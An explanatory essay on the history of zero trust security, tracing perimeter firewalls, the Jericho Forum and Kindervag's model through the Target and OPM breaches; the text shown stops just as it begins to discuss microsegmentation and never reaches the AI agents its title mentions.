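# Zero trust in computer security: where it came from, how it works, and what carries over to software and AI agents

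## What did perimeter security protect, and what did it assume?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system explicitly checks whoever or whatever asks for a file, database or service, and never grants access merely because of where the request comes from. It was a response to perimeter security, in which an organization defends its network mainly at the boundary with the outside world and trusts what is inside. Perimeter security emerged in the late 1980s and became the usual way to protect a company network in the 1990s. Its best-known critics were the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs formed in 2003, and the analyst John Kindervag, who popularized the name "zero trust" around 2010. But the engineers who built the early perimeters had already written down many of the weaknesses, and they had reasons for building them anyway.

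### Networks, firewalls and one connection

An organization's internal network connects its desktop machines, printers, file servers and payroll database, and one or more links connect that network to the internet. Data travels over both networks in small blocks called packets, each carrying the numerical addresses of the sending and receiving machines. Most packets also carry two port numbers, which identify the program at each end. Mail servers, for example, listen on port 25 by convention. The two addresses and two ports together identify a connection, as Wack and Carnahan (1994) explain in *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

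A firewall is a device or program that controls which of this traffic may cross the boundary. The simplest kind, a packet filter, checks each packet against a list of rules, from top to bottom. Bill Cheswick and Steve Bellovin, engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave an example in *Firewall Gateways* (1994). A company wants to accept outside mail at only one machine, its gateway, and to block everything from SPIGOT, a site that often mails several gigabytes at a time.

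| Rule | Action | Outside machine | Inside machine | Inside port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | block | SPIGOT | any | any |
| 2 | allow | any | the gateway | 25 |
| default | block | any | any | any |

Suppose a university's mail server opens a connection to the gateway. Its first packet carries the server's address and port, the gateway's address, and port 25. The sender is not SPIGOT, so rule 1 does not apply, but rule 2 matches and the filter forwards the packet. If the same server tries port 25 on an accountant's desktop, or the remote-login port on the gateway, neither numbered rule matches and the filter drops the packet by default.

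Such rules are easy to get wrong. To let staff send mail out, an administrator might allow every packet whose outside port is 25, the port where other people's mail servers listen. But an attacker controls the port numbers on his own machine, so he can connect from port 25 to any port on any machine inside. The fix in *Firewall Gateways* uses a marker called ACK, which is missing from the packet that opens a connection and present on practically every later one. The filter lets inside machines send to an outside port 25, and lets packets back in from port 25 only if they carry the marker. An outsider can then continue a connection but cannot start one, provided that the inside machine rejects replies to connections it never opened.

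These rules don't identify people. Many services of the time checked no more than the firewall did and took a packet's source address as proof of who had sent it. Wack and Carnahan describe how easily an insider could abuse this by waiting until a colleague had switched off her computer, giving another machine its name and address, and connecting to the server in its place.

A virtual private network, or VPN, extends the perimeter to people outside the office. Software on a laptop encrypts its traffic and sends it over the public internet to a VPN server at the edge of the organization's network. After the user logs in, the server decrypts the traffic and passes it to the internal network. In the classic arrangement, that one login lets the laptop reach much the same systems as a machine in the office.

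### The vocabulary of access

The terms for finer checks than these are older than the firewall. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined several of them for a single large computer shared by many people. To authenticate is to verify the identity of the person or other agent making a request. To authorize is to grant that identity access to certain information. A credential is the evidence a requester presents, such as a password or a cryptographic key.

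In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for the flights he is responsible for. Both have proved who they are, and they differ only in what they are authorized to do. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management.

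Saltzer and Schroeder also gave eight design principles, which security engineers still cite. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Designers therefore need a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They should also be suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since. Fail-safe defaults require a system to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone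 in and may go unnoticed.

The default row in the mail example follows the last of these principles. But the firewall does not provide complete mediation, because it checks only traffic that crosses the boundary, and a request from one internal machine to another does not pass through it. An attacker who has taken over one machine can therefore use it, and any credentials stored on it, to try to break into others. Security specialists call this lateral movement. How far the attacker gets depends on how well each internal machine is protected and how much privilege each account has.

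### Cheswick's gateway and the Morris worm

Cheswick (1990), in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, described two generations of the gateway between AT&T's internal network and the internet. The older one, named arpa, had been the company's only official link for two years. Cheswick's colleague Dave Presotto had turned off the function that passes packets straight from one network to the other, limited arpa's connections inward to four services, and refused to run sendmail, a widely used mail program, because he thought it too complicated and dangerous.

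On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program, now known as the Morris worm after the student who wrote it, began to spread across the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, estimated that the worm affected up to 6,000 of the network's just over 60,000 computers within hours. It entered through two software flaws and weak passwords. It apparently destroyed nothing, but it wasted computing and staff time. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) records that the worm also moved between neighbouring machines by exploiting the "trusted host features" common in local networks, which let a user on one listed machine run commands on another without a password.

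AT&T's internal network escaped the worm. Arpa ran neither sendmail nor the other flawed program, so the precautions had worked. But the company also had a second, unguarded link to the outside. "We got lucky," Cheswick wrote, explaining that only a few machines at the far end had a record of the link and that their operators shut them down before the worm could cross. If arpa had been infected, it would not have held the worm back. It could open mail connections to inside machines, and the worm's next step, a connection from the new victim back to arpa, ran in the direction that the rules allowed. A sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs at about that time found more than 300 with at least one known security hole.

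Cheswick wrote that Arpa's protection had by design left the internal machines untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". This is the most quoted phrase in the subject. He meant it as a warning, and was describing a fault in equipment he and his colleagues had recently replaced.

The replacement was designed with the expectation that someone would break into it. The outer machine, inet, held nothing vital or secret. A private link joined it to an inner machine, r70, which offered inet only three services: a connection to the mail port of an approved internal machine, a login connection for a user who had passed a test, and a place to send logs. In the test, r70 displayed a random number, which the user typed into a calculator-sized device holding a secret key. The user then copied the encrypted result back. Three failures ended the call. Most internal machines did not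 rely on r70's test and still asked for a password of their own, which put a second check at the resource itself decades before vendors marketed the idea. Cheswick admitted that those passwords crossed the internet unencrypted.

These measures strengthened the perimeter but did little to protect the machines inside, as Cheswick acknowledged. An intruder who took over both inet and r70 could attack the internal machines. Cheswick's best defence against infected programs that employees brought in was to keep scanning internal machines for holes and pressing their administrators to fix them.

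### The case for firewalls

By 1994 firewalls had become "a very emotional topic", in the words of one report. That February the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the internet's long-term design, brought together about 30 engineers to discuss security. Braden, Clark and colleagues (1994) published the working notes as *Report of IAB Workshop on Security in the Internet Architecture*, usually cited as RFC 1636. They recorded both sides of the firewall debate and did not claim consensus.

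Critics repeated the image of the soft center. They argued that firewalls "foster a false sense of security" and that administrators who feel safe behind one grow lax about everything inside it. Supporters answered that a firewall was an additional safeguard, not a substitute for managing the interior carefully. This reply is rather weak, because the critics were worried about what organizations would do once they had a firewall, whatever its designers advised.

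The stronger argument for firewalls is that an organization may have thousands of machines to protect. If each is reachable from outside, an attacker will look for the weakest, break into it, and use it to get further in. Without a firewall, administrators can stop this only by configuring every machine well and keeping it that way. Braden and colleagues saw firewalls more as a reaction to this administrative problem than as a solution to a security problem. They thought solving it would make firewalls mostly unnecessary, but nobody had solved it. Wack and Carnahan describe what happened after intruders' methods against sendmail became public. Three successive new versions also turned out to contain serious flaws, and each time a site without a firewall had to rush to repair every exposed machine.

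According to the workshop notes, a firewall helps some machines much more than others. The best-defended machine in the organization loses some connectivity and gets little or no extra protection. A badly run machine gains a great deal, because it is protected by the best security the organization has. The case for a firewall is therefore strong for a large company with many neglected computers, but weak for one person with one machine or for an internet provider whose subscribers have nothing in common.

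Firewalls also let organizations keep using services that were unsafe by design. NFS, a popular system for sharing disks, identified its clients only by address. Wack and Carnahan noted that a site could keep the convenience of NFS at much lower risk if a firewall blocked its traffic at the boundary. That was sensible advice in 1994, but it also shows how the inside of a network becomes vulnerable, because organizations can leave weak services in place as long as a firewall protects them.

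Wack and Carnahan conceded that there were "no firm statistics" on how vulnerable internet sites were. Reported incidents were rising steeply, but so was the size of the internet, and more people knew where to report them. The case for firewalls rested on engineering judgement and on the lack of a practical alternative for organizations with thousands of machines.

The workshop did sketch a possible starting point for an alternative. Braden and colleagues wanted to separate the decision about whether to grant access from the mechanism that enforces it. In their example, a firewall rejects an unknown connection, then opens a path for that traffic only after the requester has proved its identity to one server and obtained permission from another. In a passage on reserving network capacity, they added that a user's privileges should not depend on the user's network address.

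### What the model took for granted

Most of these engineers had reservations about the perimeter. *Firewall Gateways* recommended internal firewalls between departments, partly because trust spreads. If machine A trusts B, and B trusts C, then A trusts C whether or not A's owner knows it. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, a history of the later movement against the perimeter model, also caution that the perimeter model's advocates were less naïve than their successors claimed. Still, an organization that relied mainly on its boundary was making four assumptions.

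- Attackers are outside. The filter examines them as they try to enter, and has no further part to play once one of them controls an internal machine.
- Insiders are honest. A firewall cannot stop an employee from copying data onto a tape and walking out with it, as Wack and Carnahan pointed out. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in 1975 that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.
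- The boundary is known. AT&T's forgotten link shows how easily this fails, and any employee with a modem could create another. A locked front door, in Cheswick's comparison, "is useless if the back wall of the house is missing".
- Traffic can be inspected at the boundary. Braden and colleagues doubted this even in principle. Two people on opposite sides of a firewall can run a program of their own over any protocol that it permits, or simply attach a sensitive file to an email. In the other direction, a document that looks like data may contain instructions that the receiving computer will carry out.

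## Who argued that the perimeter was failing, and on what grounds?

Early critics had doubted all four of these assumptions, but most of them kept building perimeters. In the early 2000s, companies that bought firewalls began to share these doubts. They took their word for the alternative, "de-perimeterised", from Jon Measham, who was on a security research team at Royal Mail, the British postal service. He coined it in a 2001 paper called "Value-less security", which took its main example from the transport of cash.

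Spencer and Pizio trace the example to Philippe Regnier, the owner of a French cash-transport business. After one of his drivers died, Regnier set up a company to make the cash not worth stealing. Its containers stained the banknotes with ink if a thief forced them open, which made the notes worthless. Vans then needed less armour and guards fewer weapons. By the late 1990s cash machines used the same device, so banks could install lighter machines in more places. Having machines in more places mattered more to a bank than the notes in any one machine, because its income came from transactions across the whole network.

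Measham's lesson was that a designer should ask what an asset is worth to its owner and to a thief. If a cheap measure can destroy its worth to the thief, the wall around it matters less. For data, the nearest equivalent to ink is encryption, which works better in one respect because the thief's copy is useless while the owner still has the original. But staff have to decrypt a file to work on it, and an attacker on their machine can read it then. Ink also deters only people who want to spend the money, and encryption likewise doesn't stop someone who wants to wipe a database or shut down a service.

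### The Jericho Forum and the sieve

Measham's paper influenced a group of British-based security chiefs who had been meeting to exchange information. In 2003 they formed the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell down. The founders worked for Royal Mail, the chemicals company ICI, the oil company BP and Standard Chartered Bank. One of them, ICI's security director Paul Simmonds (2004), listed about 30 participants in *De-perimeterisation*, a conference talk in May 2004, including Boeing, Airbus, Barclays, Pfizer, the BBC and the UK Cabinet Office.

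The Forum's members were customers who wanted to put pressure on suppliers. Simmonds complained in iTnews' *World without frontiers* that companies had been "content to take what the vendors churned out". The Forum planned to publish a common set of requirements and show vendors how much buying power was behind it.

The case against the perimeter began with traffic that every company lets in. Firewalls admit email and web pages because companies need them to do business, and by 2004 many other kinds of program were sending their data inside web traffic. If that traffic is encrypted, the firewall cannot read it. Simmonds pointed to Blaster, a worm that had affected most global companies the year before and that needs only one infected PC inside the network to spread. He told a journalist that year that the border had become "a sieve, keeping out the lumps", though it still stopped unskilled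 attackers using borrowed tools.

The boundary was also getting harder to locate. Paul Dorey, security chief at Barclays and later at BP, told Spencer and Pizio that people inside the company needed to use systems outside it, while outsiders needed to use systems that the company ran. Oil firms took in data from contractors who surveyed the seabed or maintained the rigs, and some oil firm employees worked in other companies' offices. It was unclear which side of the firewall these people belonged on.

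Simmonds's most telling example comes from AstraZeneca, a drug company where he also ran security. He recalled in a 2022 interview that it had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 firewall rules. He did not know what the rules were for, and nobody had documented them. *The Perimeter Problem* (Garfinkel, 2005), written from outside the Forum, described the same situation. Companies open holes in their firewalls when they form a partnership, and after a merger or two hardly anyone knows which holes still serve a purpose, so administrators leave them open for fear of breaking something. The best argument for firewalls in 1994 had been that one well-run checkpoint is easier to manage than thousands of machines, but a checkpoint with 2,500 unexplained rules was no longer well run.

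The argument against the perimeter was also commercial. Simmonds estimated that connecting a new sales office to the corporate network took one to six months of leasing lines, setting up routers and negotiating with the local telephone company. If the company's systems were safe to use over the open internet, staff could rent a serviced office, plug in their PCs and start within days. These were the problems of very large multinationals, but Spencer and Pizio note that the Forum presented them as the future of business in general. A firm with one office and few partners had less reason to worry about them.

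### Shrinking a perimeter and removing it

The Forum spent years denying that "de-perimeterisation" meant switching off firewalls. Simmonds's slides list what the word does not mean, starting with "simply removing your border security". Hachman (2004), in *Researchers Debate Information Security at Black Hat*, likewise reported that Simmonds did not advocate dropping firewalls altogether. Simmonds's argument was that properly secured data would not need one. The word itself invited the misreading, and Simmonds added to the confusion with a talk subtitle that called border security obsolete.

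The Forum's own phrase was "shrinking perimeters". If a company removes the firewall in front of its payroll database and changes nothing else, the database is open to the internet. To shrink the perimeter, the company moves the checks to the database itself, which accepts only encrypted connections, refuses anyone without rights to payroll data, and shows each permitted user only the records they may see. The outer firewall can stay to filter out noise, but the database's safety no longer depends on it. Simmonds told Spencer and Pizio that a perimeter shrunk to a single asset is in effect no longer a perimeter.

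In his talk Simmonds took this as far as the single file. When someone copies a file to another server, the copy normally takes its access rights from its creator and its new location, so a confidential document can become public by accident. He wanted files that carried their own encryption and permissions, so that a copy had exactly the same protection as the original. This was the last of four phases:

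1. Move services for outsiders beyond the perimeter and let staff work over the internet.
2. Reduce the border to a sieve, and require encryption and authentication on internal connections.
3. Check each connection against the user's rights to the data.
4. Build the protection into the data.

He put all four on a chart running from 2004 to 2008, but admitted that there were still no agreed standards for classifying data and no good way to authenticate another company's employees.

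The Forum condensed its position into 11 "commandments", which it revised in May 2007. The Jericho Forum meant them as a benchmark for judging products and designs. Six of their demands matter most for what came later:

- Protection should fit the asset at risk, and it is generally easier to protect something from close by. Boundary firewalls may continue to give basic protection, but systems and data must be able to protect themselves (commandment 1).
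- Every device must be able to keep to its security policy on an untrusted network, including the raw internet (5).
- People, processes and technology must have "declared and transparent levels of trust" before any transaction, and each side must be able to authenticate the other (6 and 7). The level may vary with the user's role, the risk of the transaction and the location. Location therefore still counts, as one piece of evidence among several.
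- An organization should be able to accept another's authentication of its own staff, without creating a second account for each of them (8).
- No single person should hold all the keys and privileges, and this includes administrators (10).
- Data should be secure by default when stored, sent or used, so that removing the protection takes a deliberate decision (11).

Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults and least privilege are recognizable in the commandments. The Forum added the setting, in which data and users constantly cross between organizations that don't control each other. The commandments are requirements, though, and don't include a design that would meet them.

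### The contemporary objections

Most critics agreed that the perimeter was failing. In *The Jericho Forum* (2005), a post on his TaoSecurity blog, Richard Bejtlich agreed that individual machines should be able to defend themselves, but he worried about what would happen if one failed. If all the controls are on the machine, an attacker who takes it over defeats them all at once, whereas a separate device in the network can still stop a worm from reaching the next machine. This is a good argument, and it applies to any scheme that moves security onto the thing it protects.

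Garfinkel added that blocking a new attack with one firewall rule is faster than updating every computer. He had worked at MIT, where tens of thousands of computers ran without a general perimeter on a network that everyone assumed to be hostile, but he still wanted a perimeter as an extra layer. Jason Rahl, a network analyst who replied to the column, had seen a worse outcome at his former workplace, where departments relied on firewall software on each computer. When someone found a flaw in that software, attackers compromised the whole infrastructure.

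Garfinkel also cited a 2005 survey in which insiders accounted for less than 7 percent of the money that respondents lost to computer crime. He concluded that perimeters do more good than harm, even if they make people careless about internal security. The figure is evidence against the claim that most attackers are employees. It doesn't weaken the Forum's main argument, because such a survey counts an outsider who gets through the perimeter as an outsider, however much weak internal security helped him.

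The Forum and its critics disagreed less than it seemed. Simmonds had described de-perimeterisation as "defence in depth", the same doctrine that Garfinkel accused the Forum of ignoring. Companies kept their firewalls anyway. Four years after the Forum was founded, Information Age wrote in *The Jericho Forum’s demolition framework* that the Forum had attracted plenty of attention but made slow progress in practice.

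The Forum nevertheless declared success when it closed on 1 November 2013. Two officials of The Open Group, the standards consortium that hosted the Forum, wrote that de-perimeterisation was now an established "fact" (Dobson and Hietala, 2013). They cited cloud computing and employees' use of their own devices. Both had moved company data out of the building, so the Forum's forecast was right, but this doesn't show that companies had adopted its remedy.

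### Kindervag's report

In September 2010, John Kindervag, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Forrester Research, gave the remedy a more successful name, the Zero Trust Model. He introduced it in *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), whose title refers to Cheswick's soft center. Much of the paper's argument is based on a crime.

Philip Cummings worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of TeleData Communications, which supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. The job gave him access to client passwords and subscription codes. A Nigerian crime syndicate offered him $60 per credit report. He programmed a laptop to download the reports automatically, and the downloads continued until 2002, long after he had left the company. Ford Motor Credit discovered the downloads, which TeleData and the bureaus had missed, when it reviewed its bills from the credit bureau Experian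 after consumers complained of identity theft. The US government put the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million. Cummings went to prison for 14 years.

Kindervag used the case to show that threats come from inside, but it is only a loose example. Cummings was an insider at a supplier, and for much of the scheme he was not an insider at all. The codes were genuine, so a system that checked them on every request would still have let him in. Changing the codes when he left would have stopped him, and an alarm on unusual numbers of downloads might have too. The case is good evidence for withdrawing access promptly and monitoring how people use it, but much weaker evidence about internal and external networks.

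From there Kindervag went on to four "pitfalls" of network security.

1. **Nobody can say which side of a firewall is the trusted one.** Firewalls came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted". Kindervag has since traced the whole idea to this design. As he explained to Parthier, in *Zero Trust*, an undated interview, the internal network had a trust level of 100 and the external network a level of 0, and traffic from the higher level to the lower needed no rule. Data could therefore leave the company unchecked.
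2. **"Trust but verify" is a joke.** Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb to Mikhail Gorbachev when they signed a nuclear arms treaty in 1987, and both men laughed, because the treaty rested entirely on verification. Security staff had taken up the slogan and, according to Kindervag, did a lot of trusting and very little verifying. He gave no figures for this.
3. **Malicious insiders often hold positions of trust.** Cynthia Whitehead, a branch manager at the staffing company Randstad, put more than a dozen former employees back on the payroll and collected about $300,000 of their wages over three years. Kindervag also listed 26 insider breaches from the first half of 2010. Without a matching count of attacks by outsiders, the list shows that insider crime happens but not how large a share it makes up.
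4. **Trust does not apply to packets.** People trust one another, Kindervag argued, and it makes no sense to carry the word over to blocks of data moving across a wire.

No network check on Whitehead's identity or location would have stopped her fraud, because her job gave her access to both the personnel records and the payroll. The Jericho Forum's rule about dividing privileges between people comes closer to addressing the problem.

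Kindervag proposed three concepts to replace the old model. The first is that users should reach every resource securely, regardless of location. Security staff should treat all traffic as a threat until they have verified that it is authorized, inspected and secured. They should also protect internal data from insiders just as they would protect data on the public internet. In practice, this often means encrypting connections inside the building too.

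The second is to strictly enforce least privilege. Kindervag's example was a group of State Department employees who looked up the passport files of presidential candidates in 2008, one of them out of "idle curiosity". Many companies already based each user's access rights on their role, a method Kindervag accepted but didn't insist on.

His third concept, to inspect and log all traffic, was the furthest from common practice. Many companies logged some internal traffic, but a log cannot help prevent a theft if nobody reads it until afterwards. Kindervag wanted tools that analysed internal traffic as it passed, because he argued that watching one network is easier than monitoring hundreds of applications separately. He credited part of this idea to Bejtlich's earlier work on network monitoring. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), a retrospective by a professional association, called this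 concept the most forward-looking of the three, because in 2010 storage and bandwidth were so expensive that companies commonly kept only a fraction of their logs.

This third concept is in tension with the first, because Kindervag asked for more encryption as well as more inspection, and encrypted traffic is hard to inspect. The Jericho Forum had already made that point about firewalls. A device can decrypt the traffic, examine it and encrypt it again, but it can then read everything it decrypts, which makes it a very attractive target.

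### Does trust apply to packets?

Kindervag's most original argument is that there is no basis for trusting one packet on a network more than another, wherever it came from. He reasoned that packets are the network's only source of information about a sender. A packet contains assertions, such as a source address, but nothing in it can show whether they are true or forged, let alone what the sender intends.

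This is a sound argument against trust based on location, which an insider can exploit by borrowing a colleague's network address. But Kindervag went further and wrote that in computer systems "identity is ultimately unknowable". He added that even a password proves little if somebody puts a gun to your head. Taken literally, this would make his own second concept unworkable. A company cannot limit payroll data to payroll clerks unless it can decide, with reasonable confidence, that a request comes from a payroll clerk.

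Packets can also carry much better evidence than an address. The encrypted reply in Cheswick's login test travelled in ordinary packets, and it established that the sender could use the secret key. An access decision can reasonably rest on that, although the reply did not prove that the user was honest, that nobody was threatening the user, or that nobody had stolen the device.

Harbison's 1997 report, *Trusting in computer systems*, separated "trust" from "trustworthy" and argued that most uses of "trust" in computing are statements about trustworthiness. In those terms, Kindervag showed that a place on the internal network is no evidence of trustworthiness, but not that a system can do without trust. A company that follows his advice still relies on its login service, encryption keys and inspection devices, and an attacker who controls those can get past the checks. The Jericho Forum had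 asked for trust to be declared and measured, which is nearly the opposite of Kindervag's language, but both wanted evidence in place of assumption.

The name "zero trust" also suggested a low opinion of employees. Within two months, Kindervag (2010) tried to correct this in *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*, explaining that the model does not imply that employees are untrustworthy and that the word "trust" should not apply to packets, network traffic and data.

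The same report proposed dividing the network into many small zones, each with its own perimeter and holding resources of a similar kind. Kindervag called each zone a "microcore and perimeter". A central "segmentation gateway" would connect the zones and inspect all traffic between them. This design is an early form of what vendors now sell as microsegmentation, which divides a network into very small zones and sets a rule for each permitted connection between them. It resembles the Jericho Forum's shrinking perimeters, but the Forum wanted data eventually to carry its own protection, using open standards, while Kindervag put the protection in a powerful new device at the center of the network. He conceded that not all of the technology existed yet, and named five companies whose products were close.

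### Who had the idea first?

Several parties claim credit for zero trust, though partly for different things. People often credit the phrase to Stephen Marsh, who wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling in 1994. Virtualization Review's *After Vendor Hype, Forrester Publishes Its Own Definition of 'Zero Trust'* (2022) repeats that attribution from Wikipedia. Kindervag's side rejects it. Parthier says that Kindervag searched all the accessible sources before publishing and found nothing on zero trust, and that Marsh had written about the trustworthiness of digital systems, "the exact opposite".

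Marsh used the phrase "zero trust" first, in his thesis, but the security model did not come from him. He was modelling how software agents might decide whether to cooperate. He gave one agent *x*'s trust in another agent *y* a value *T*, where −1 ≤ *T* < 1. A value of −1 is complete distrust, and Marsh excluded +1 because blind trust involves no judgement. Zero is the neutral point, which Marsh distinguished from distrust, and it typically applies to an agent that *x* has only just met. The value changes as the agents gain experience of each other, and *x* cooperates once its trust is high enough for the situation. His scheme does not deal with firewalls or require a check on every request.

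The Jericho Forum has a better claim to the idea than Kindervag. The Open Group, which hosted the Forum and so has an interest in the matter, maintains that the Forum first developed the core of zero trust. Kindervag's own report supports this, since he acknowledges in an endnote to his first concept that zero trust "builds upon the deperimeter ideas first socialized by the Jericho Forum". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also traced the idea from the Forum to Kindervag in its 2020 guide to zero trust. Before the Forum, engineers at the 1994 workshop had already proposed that a user's privileges should not depend on a network address.

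The US Defense Department was working on something similar at about the same time. It wanted one network for highly sensitive information that could run over many kinds of link, some of them in hostile territory. Its "black core" design, set out in a 2007 document, encrypted data all the way from sender to receiver, so the links in between did not have to be safe. ("Black" is the military term for data that is already encrypted.) Spencer and Pizio treat it as a parallel project that needed many of the same technologies, and suggest that it may have prepared the US government for the later model. They leave open how independent it was of the Forum.

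Google makes the boldest claim. Fierce Network's *Google Cloud powers zero trust updates with AI* reports that Jeanette Manfra, a director at Google Cloud, said at a press event that the company "largely invented what became known as zero trust", but notes that the consensus favours Kindervag. Google did rebuild its own internal access on these lines, in a project called BeyondCorp, whereas the Forum and Kindervag had published only principles and designs. But its claim to the idea itself comes too late, because Simmonds was presenting his four phases in 2004.

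Kindervag's main contribution was to make the idea easy to sell. In Spencer and Pizio's account, the Forum had tried to tell vendors what companies wanted, and with zero trust the vendors also knew how to market it. Simmonds had listed things that de-perimeterisation was not, ending with "a sales opportunity". By 2022 so many vendors had defined zero trust to suit their products that Forrester published its own definition and complained about the hype.

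The new name came with a simplified history. Kindervag opened his report with "We want our network to be like an M&M", which he called an old saying and the motto of a generation of security professionals. Cheswick had used the image to describe a fault, and had warned about insiders in the same paper. Spencer and Pizio call this a selective memory that made earlier approaches look more naïve than they were. They also think it was useful, because a clear contrast between old and new thinking helped people change their systems. Kindervag was writing from his own experience, and the motto may well have been common among people who ran firewalls in the 1990s, even though the engineers who designed the early ones knew it described a fault.

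## What happens when an attacker gets inside a trusted network?

Kindervag's main examples in 2010 were people whose jobs had given them access. In each of two large American breaches over the next five years, an outsider logged in with a contractor's password, moved on to much more valuable systems, and stole records on millions of people.

### Target, 2013

The main official account of the theft from the retailer Target is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside technical analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so parts of the account are only probable. A "kill chain" is the series of steps an attacker has to complete. Researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced the idea in 2011, and it is appealing because a defender needs to break only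 one step.

The attackers who breached Target began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that logged in to Target's network to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. At least two months before the breach, they emailed Fazio malware that may have recorded the company's passwords. Fazio relied on a free anti-malware program for home users that did not monitor in real time.

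On 12 November 2013 the attackers entered Target's network with Fazio's credentials. A second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, could have stopped them, but Target rarely asked its low-level contractors for one. The card industry's security standard required a second factor for remote access to payment systems, and an assessor had found Target compliant that autumn. The rule did not cover Fazio's billing account because billing was not technically part of the payment system.

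The attackers nevertheless got from billing to the cash registers, and the committee's staff could not establish how. A former member of Target's security team thought the supplier portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. The attackers may also have used a default account belonging to a program for managing the company's computers. Whatever the route, nothing along it checked whether someone who had come in through a supplier's account needed to reach a cash register.

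The attackers first put their malware on a few registers, and by 30 November they had infected most of the registers. The malware copied card data from a register's memory just before the register sent the data to the payment processor. Versions of the malware sold for about $2,000. A McAfee researcher called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", but a Homeland Security official told Congress it was sophisticated. If each register had run only programs on an approved list, the malware would probably not have started.

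Target was best equipped to stop the final step, getting the data out. Its intrusion-detection software raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed or updated the program that would send the data, and it decoded the destination addresses. Its antivirus software had flagged the same server a few days earlier. The security team did not react, and had not let the software delete malware automatically. The alerts carried only the generic name "malware.binary", so staff who saw many false alarms may have taken them for more of the same. Over two weeks from 2 December, the attackers sent 11 gigabytes of data to a server in Russia, always between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with the day's traffic. Restricting outgoing connections to a list of approved servers would have blocked the transfers.

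Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December and removed most of the malware three days later. By then the attackers had been inside its network for 33 days. They took 40 million card numbers, along with names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses for up to 70 million customers.

The Target breach supports critics of perimeter security better than Cummings's case did, because the thieves were outsiders and the decisive failure came after they had logged in. But Target also ignored working alarms, and a new network design would not have fixed that.

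### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014 and 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's personnel department. At the time, it also held the background investigations the government carries out before trusting someone with secrets. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority's staff on the House Oversight Committee, describes two intruders, whom it calls Hacker X1 and Hacker X2.

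In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder, X1, for a while to learn what it could. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the plan was flawed because OPM thought it had only one intruder. On 7 May, while staff watched X1, a second intruder, X2, logged in with credentials issued to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations. OPM removed X1 on 27 May, but X2 remained in the network.

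The dates in the table come from the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). The committee criticized OPM's lack of a second authentication factor and its poor visibility into its own network traffic. The other missing checks are inferences from the route the intruders took.

| Date | What the intruders did | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Entered the network; investigators found the traces in 2015 | Monitoring of internal traffic |
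| Spring 2014 | X1 copied technical documents about the systems that held the investigations | A block on the copying, while OPM watched |
| 7 May 2014 | X2 logged in as a contractor and installed malware | A second factor |
| June 2014 | X2 opened a session on sensitive servers and probably reached the mainframe | A limit on where that login could go |
| July–August 2014 | X2 copied the background investigations | An alarm on bulk copying |
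| December 2014 | X2 crossed to an Interior Department data center and copied personnel records | A fresh check between the two agencies |
| March 2015 | X2 copied fingerprint data | The same alarm on bulk copying |

A witness told the committee that the documents X1 took might have contained account names, machine names and network addresses for the critical systems. SecurityWeek reported that the committee's staff thought X2 may have used them. If so, OPM's decision to watch X1 helped X2 find those systems.

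A contractor on OPM's security team noticed suspicious traffic to a site called opmsecurity.org, and OPM reported it on 15 April 2015. Someone had registered the site to Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. By then X2 had been inside for 343 days, since the May login, and the first evidence of the same operation dates from December 2013. The stolen data covered 21.5 million people in the background investigations and 4.2 million in the personnel records. Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model* reports that the thieves also had the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

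The House Oversight Committee's top recommendation to federal agencies was to reorganize their security around zero trust, five years before the White House ordered them to. Infosecurity Magazine's *US House Recommends 'Zero-Trust' Model for Insider Data Access* quotes the committee's definition of the model, which is based on the idea that users inside a network are "no more trustworthy than users outside".

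The breach gives this recommendation only partial support. A second factor on the contractor's account might have stopped the login of 7 May, and the government's own rules already required one. The committee itself blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", which is an odd reason to recommend a new technical model. The committee's Democrats also objected that the report was incomplete. But a second factor only checks users when they log in, and traces of intruders go back to 2012, so X2's sponsors might have had another way in. Once X2 was inside, the lack of further checks let it get from one contractor's login to OPM's records, both on OPM's own network and in the Interior Department's data center. Least privilege would also have had limits, because a contractor who investigates people's backgrounds has to see some of those records, and X2 later obtained credentials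 with greater privileges.

### What dividing the network achieves

In a flat network, any machine can open a connection to any other. With 1,000 machines, each can reach 999 others, which makes 999,000 possible one-way connections, and an intruder can try any of them. If the administrators introduce microsegmentation and let each machine reach only the five others it needs for its work, 5,000 connections remain, about half of one percent of the original number.

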